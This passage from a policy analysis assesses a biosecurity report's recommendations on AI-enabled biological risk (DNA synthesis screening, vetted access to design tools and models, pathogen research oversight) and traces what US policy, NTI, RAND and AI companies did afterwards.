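Suppose a university laboratory wants to design an enzyme that helps laundry detergent work in cold water. It plans to use a BDT that the developer has put at level 3, because the tool can design working proteins very unlike natural ones. If Carter and Butchello's framework and all the DNA checks were in force, the laboratory would go through these steps:

1. It asks for access. For use through an API, the developer or a hosting platform checks the researcher's email address and university affiliation. If the laboratory wants its own copy, the host also confirms the researcher's identity, perhaps by video call, looks for publications and asks what the tool is for. The licence forbids sharing the copy.
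2. It designs the enzyme. If the laboratory uses the API, the host watches for unusual numbers of requests and for anything involving high-risk pathogens. A detergent enzyme raises no concern. The tool attaches a signed record to the finished design.
3. It orders the DNA. The supplier confirms who the customer is, then screens the sequence. It finds no match and fills the order. If it had found one, a member of staff would have asked about the project and probably wanted the biosafety officer's approval.
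4. If the laboratory has a benchtop synthesiser, it doesn't need step 3. The manufacturer checks the university before selling it the machine, and the machine screens the sequence before making the DNA.

Of these, Dybul firmly demands only the screening of DNA orders. The access checks depend on what the task forces decide, and the working groups would have to settle the arrangements for benchtop machines. Helena also doesn't assign anyone to connect the checks. The host knows what the laboratory asked the tool to do, and the supplier knows what the laboratory bought, but neither can compare the two without something like the signed record.

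This laboratory might complete the whole process with a few emails, but an independent inventor with the same idea and no university address would have a harder time.

### Pathogen research, funders and outbreaks

Dybul's fourth recommendation addresses whether a risky experiment should happen at all, which those checks don't determine. It covers both accidents and misuse. Under it, governments would update their definitions of dangerous pathogens to keep up with gene synthesis, tighten oversight of ePPP research and set up independent review. Riskier projects would get closer review, and funders would look for safer alternatives to the most dangerous ones.

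Independent review is a good idea, because an agency that funds an experiment has some interest in thinking it worthwhile. Dybul does not say who would appoint the reviewers or whether they could stop a project. Health authorities and academic bodies should also extend oversight to AI-enabled biology, though it is hard to define which work that should cover. Rivera recommends a narrow definition of the computer-based pathogen research that would need review before funding and again before release. A broad definition could cover a lot of ordinary vaccine work.

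Under the fifth recommendation, research funders would make biosafety and biosecurity part of their job, with regular reviews and extra grant money for safety. Working groups would recommend risk-benefit assessments for AI research that could cause large-scale harm, and develop norms for sharing hazardous data. This is Dybul's main answer to the worry about published data, but he doesn't say which data sets should have limits.

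There are examples of managed access to copy. The US All of Us health research programme, which Rivera admires, lets researchers qualify once for access to sensitive human data by taking training and passing an exam, and their institution accepts responsibility for them. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, is building managed access into its own AI system for pandemic preparedness. A funder can impose such conditions on its grantees, but a company that pays for its own research doesn't have to accept them.

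Finally, Dybul asks governments and international bodies to invest in disease surveillance and outbreak response. This is the easiest recommendation to defend, since it would help against a natural pandemic even if AI never contributed to an attack. It is in slight tension with Helena's campaign against DEEP VZN, because surveillance also involves collecting samples and sharing sequences. Helena proposes building biosafety and biosecurity into the surveillance. The recommendation gives no budget or target, and the text doesn't explain the "accountability measures" mentioned in the heading.

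### Thresholds, deadlines and costs

It made sense for the report to be firm about screening DNA orders and tentative about AI. Suppliers had been screening orders for years, so governments knew roughly what requiring it would involve. There was much less experience with managed access to biological design tools, and a detailed rule written in 2023 might well have been a bad one.

But a task force without a deadline can easily leave its question unanswered. Dybul wants the task forces set up immediately and the AI safeguards put in place "rapidly", but Helena gives no dates for either. It also doesn't specify which model capabilities should trigger restrictions, or how reliably a supplier should catch dangerous orders. Except for mandatory screening, it is therefore hard to tell whether a government has done what Dybul asked.

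Monrad and colleagues at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio have set measurable targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers, which is a useful check on the other two targets.

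Nobody has estimated what Dybul's proposals would cost. DNA suppliers would have to pay for screening, though they could pass the cost on to laboratories. Controlled access needs servers, lawyers and staff to check users. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap or free hosting to developers who follow the rules. The extra grant money Dybul recommends could cover some of this, but Helena doesn't say how much, so a funder could comply by adding almost nothing.

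## How the report was received and what became of its proposals

Dybul's statement had a small, specialist readership. Within about seven months, people working on AI and biological risk had cited it in testimony to the US Senate and in advice to a federal agency. It seems to have received little press coverage, though, and no detailed published criticism.

The lack of critics is only weak evidence of the report's merit, because there was little in it for an opponent to attack. Many biosecurity experts already wanted DNA screening, and on the more controversial question of access to AI models, Dybul only asked task forces to consider it. Rivera's objections to managed access would apply to Dybul's version of the idea as much as to anyone else's.

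### Who cited it

SecureBio made the most direct use of the statement in February 2024, when NIST asked for advice on its duties under President Biden's executive order on AI. Esvelt and colleagues cited Dybul on thresholds for releasing models, and they cited the statement on customer checks. They suggested that agencies might host some models and verify anyone who wanted access. Agencies could then see how people used the models, and well-meaning scientists could still use them for vaccine and drug research. Helena's summary doesn't mention hosting by agencies, so that idea may have come from another paper they cited in the same place.

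Esvelt and colleagues relied more on Sandbrink than on Helena for their account of the danger. That seems sensible, since Sandbrink had explained in much more detail how AI might help an attacker.

In late 2023 a group of academics also compiled 25 possible safeguards for biological design tools, drawing partly on Dybul's statement and partly on *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023), a report for NTI by Carter, Wheeler and colleagues. The group thought seven of the safeguards particularly promising, including DNA synthesis screening and Know Your Customer checks.

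These citations show that specialists found the statement useful. Helena claims rather more for it.

### Helena's claims of influence

Helena says the statement and related discussions influenced three kinds of document: presidential orders about AI, testimony to the US Senate about its dangers, and reports prompted by the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Helena links to one example of each: Biden's order, testimony by Tom Inglesby, and the NTI report.

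Inglesby's testimony dates the statement to July 2023, early enough for it to have influenced all three. But a lot was happening that year:

- In June, Soice and colleagues described the MIT classroom exercise, and Sandbrink called for independent testing of models before release and universal screening of synthetic DNA.
- On 8 July, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) received the Institute for Progress' *How AI Can Help Prevent Biosecurity Disasters* (2023). This think tank, also known as IFP, proposed testing LLMs before release, ideally with a government-led team, and restricting access to the few riskiest BDTs. It credited Sandbrink with the distinction between the two kinds of tool.
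- Later in July, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, with independent experts checking for biosecurity risks among other things.
- In August, NTI held a virtual workshop to discuss its draft findings and recommendations.
- On 30 October, Biden signed the executive order and NTI launched its report.
- On 8 November, Inglesby testified.

By the time Dybul's statement appeared, other people had already proposed its main ideas about AI models and DNA. Some had raised the general problem even earlier. In October 2022, before Helena began its review, Congresswoman Anna Eshoo urged the White House to address biosecurity risks from AI.

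#### The Senate testimony

Helena's claim about the testimony is the only one of the three supported by a citation. Inglesby directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Inglesby (2023), in *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD*, cited Dybul after warning a Senate health subcommittee that malicious people could exploit DNA suppliers that screened badly or not at all. In his next sentence he called for mandatory screening, as Helena had recommended, to "secure the digital-to-physical frontier", a phrase that was also Helena's.

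The statement very probably affected how Inglesby made the case, but it is much less likely to have changed Inglesby's mind, because the Johns Hopkins center, other biosecurity researchers and some DNA suppliers had already been calling for a rule that people buy DNA only from suppliers that screen properly. Inglesby also asked Congress to commission a rapid assessment of the worst biological risks and to make developers test dangerous models, without citing Dybul for either request.

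#### The executive order

"Biosecurity in the Age of AI" had much in common with the policies Biden ordered. He told OSTP to create a framework for screening DNA orders, and told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that followed it. He also told NIST to write guidance on red-teaming AI models, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the Commerce Department.

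In each case Biden's version was weaker, or at least narrower, than what Dybul wanted. The screening rule covered only people who received federal funding. Inglesby understood that the president lacked the legal power to go further, so Congress would have to act. He also pointed out that companies did not have to test their models, but only had to report the results if they did.

Executive orders don't normally cite think-tank reports, so the lack of a citation isn't evidence for or against the report's influence. Helena says it briefed senior members of the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which Biden directed to report on how AI could help people make biological and other weapons. The briefings could plausibly have influenced the order, but Helena doesn't give their dates, and they may have taken place after it.

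Many others were talking to the same officials. OSTP had received written proposals from the Institute for Progress, and its assistant director for biosecurity, Greg McKelvey, took part in NTI's project. Helena may well have added to the pressure, but the screening and testing provisions would probably have been much the same without Helena's report.

#### The NTI report

This is the weakest of the three claims. Carter and colleagues cite neither Helena nor Dybul in their 79 endnotes, although they cite Soice and colleagues twice. They based their report on interviews with more than 30 experts and on the August workshop. Their published list of participants lists nobody as a representative of Helena.

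Both documents call for legally required DNA screening, testing of AI models and more spending on pandemic preparedness. But NTI had been working on DNA screening since at least 2019, so it did not need Helena to suggest it. The priorities also differed. Carter and colleagues concentrated on safeguards for AI models because they thought new solutions were most needed there, whereas Dybul was firmest about DNA screening.

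None of this rules out influence through conversation, since some of the experts NTI consulted could have been at Bellagio and repeated what they heard there. Helena wants credit for the discussions, but its confidentiality makes it impossible to check whether this happened.

### DNA screening since 2023

OSTP published its screening framework on 29 April 2024. The framework applied to anyone receiving federal life-science funding, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The framework's rules for benchtop synthesisers partly addressed Dybul's worry about people who make DNA themselves.

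President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the framework was a separate document. In May, Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The new version was to encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. NTI welcomed this part of Trump's order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*.

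The 90-day deadline passed in August 2025, and the government issued its new screening policy about 15 months late, in November 2026. In the meantime, suppliers and laboratories knew the rules would change but not how, which is unlikely to have encouraged spending on screening systems.

The new policy binds only federal grantees, but it may also lead to screening of other customers' orders. A supplier that sells to universities has to screen their orders, and may find it simpler to screen everyone's. But a supplier with only private customers can ignore the policy, and an attacker would presumably look for such a supplier.

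Inglesby had asked Congress in 2023 to close this gap by letting the health department require screening for every buyer in the United States, whoever was paying. He cited a poll in which 61% of Americans supported extending the requirement and 12% opposed it. The open letter that GEN covered in 2026 also called for mandatory screening and for suppliers to keep records.

Even a universal American rule would leave out much of the gene synthesis market. Inglesby estimated that about 60% of the market was outside North America, and wanted an international agreement to cover that share.

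Dybul's firmest recommendation has become American policy, but only for publicly funded science. It is hard to credit Helena with this partial success, because some suppliers were screening long before 2023 and two administrations with very different views on AI have supported some version of the requirement.

### Risky pathogen research

Trump's May 2025 order also covered "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the dangerous kind overlaps heavily with what Dybul called research on enhanced pathogens of pandemic potential. The White House wanted federal funding agreements to include enforcement terms for researchers who broke the rules, and it wanted the policy reviewed at least every four years.

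This gives Dybul some of what he asked for, because penalties make oversight tighter. But an agency that enforces the terms of its own grants is not the independent reviewer he wanted.

Four years is also a long time for definitions of dangerous pathogens to go without an update. ChatGPT came out only four years before November 2026. Officials could review the policy more often, but the order doesn't require them to.

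Definitions were already a problem under Biden. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, said in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* that existing rules on risky research did not adequately define which characteristics made a pathogen or toxin concerning. It asked how experts would then judge the risk with and without AI.

Restricting research too broadly can also do harm. NTI warned that Trump's order threatened research that protects Americans from biological threats and helps the world prepare for pandemics. Dybul's idea of matching the review to the risk seems better than treating a broad category of research as suspect.

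Scientists and officials had been arguing about gain-of-function research for years before 2023, and Helena doesn't claim to have influenced this order.

### What AI companies have done

AI companies have gone further on biological safeguards than governments have required. They started before Dybul's statement could have had much effect. Anthropic described its red-teaming for biological risks in July 2023, the month the statement appeared. By October, Carter and colleagues had found that many LLM developers were already training models to refuse dangerous requests.

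Dybul's most tentative suggestion, controlling who can use powerful models, is now a commercial practice. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing biomedical research or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos.

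This is close to a Know Your Customer rule for AI. A vaccine laboratory can apply for help that Anthropic won't give to an anonymous member of the public. It also deals with the common complaint that safety filters get in the way of the scientists who most need the model.

However, Dybul wanted access rules tied to a body with enforcement powers. Anthropic writes its own rules, decides who qualifies and could change its policy. If a competitor offered the same abilities to everyone, Anthropic's checks would achieve much less.

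Vetted access is also less useful for biological design tools (BDTs), since so many are already open. In 2023, Carter and colleagues listed 15 of their 19 example BDTs as open source, compared with two of their eight example general-purpose LLMs. These examples were not a full survey, but the difference is large.

### Task forces and international forums

Governments have mostly set up AI safety institutes to test models, rather than the high-level task forces Dybul wanted. Both the UK and the United States had done so by the time of the November 2023 summit, where the United States and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration recognised biotechnology as an area of particular risk from AI.

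The institutes do some of what Dybul had in mind for the technical working groups. They give a government its own experts, so it doesn't have to rely on a company's claims about a model. But testing models is a narrower job than the one Dybul gave the task forces.

The nearest international equivalent came from NTI. Carter and colleagues had recommended an "AI-Bio Forum" where developers, biosecurity experts and officials could agree on good practice, and more than 25 experts later met in Cambridge, England, to work on NTI's research agenda. NTI now runs the AIxBio Global Forum, which its *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* describes as a platform for industry and scientific leaders, policymakers and others to identify and reduce AIxBio risks.

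In July 2025 the forum issued a public statement calling for urgent action to prevent misuse, signed by experts in AI, biology and international security. NTI then presented it at an event in Geneva, where a working group was discussing how to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. According to NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025), the event was meant to explore what the treaty's members, companies and civil society could do.

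The forum can only persuade, but NTI was shrewd to recommend a body that it could set up itself. Dybul's task forces needed presidents and prime ministers to create them, and Helena had no way to make them do so.

### Helena's later work

Helena returned to the subject on 14 and 15 January 2026, when it held a workshop in Washington, D.C., with RAND's Center for AI, Security, and Technology. The 22 participants included AI researchers, biotechnology and industry leaders, biosecurity experts and ethicists. Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues published the results that May in *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*.

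The organisers divided the participants into small teams and gave them different parts of the "risk chain", their term for the series of conditions that could lead from an AI system to biological harm. The parts included the abilities of AI models, weak points in infrastructure and supply chains, and gaps in governance. Each team had to propose measures that would make a big difference, whether technical, such as a change to a model, or related to policy, daily operations or how an organisation works.

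The teams then had to identify what each measure depended on, how it might fail and what trade-offs it involved. They also drafted preliminary plans for carrying out the measures and said who should be responsible for what.

This method is better than the one Helena used in 2023, at least for producing proposals that somebody can act on, because participants had to settle who should act and what might go wrong. Helena's summary of Dybul's statement often leaves those questions open. But 22 people working for two days can't test whether a measure would succeed, and Attal-Juncqua and colleagues present the results as a varied set of options.

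RAND published another report in August 2026. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), it set out nine strategies aimed at the range of people who might use AI to design and release a biological weapon, and treated the danger as potentially catastrophic but manageable. RAND has studied this problem since 2023, so the workshop with Helena may not have influenced the report.

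Helena's emphasis has also shifted since 2023, when it relied mainly on the digital-to-physical frontier. After a later summit in Mexico, it published an essay rejecting the choice between a surveillance state and chaotic misuse of AI. The essay describes "the real vulnerability" as the world's inability to notice biological threats early enough to respond in a measured way. This concern is closest to the last of Dybul's six recommendations, on early warning and outbreak response.
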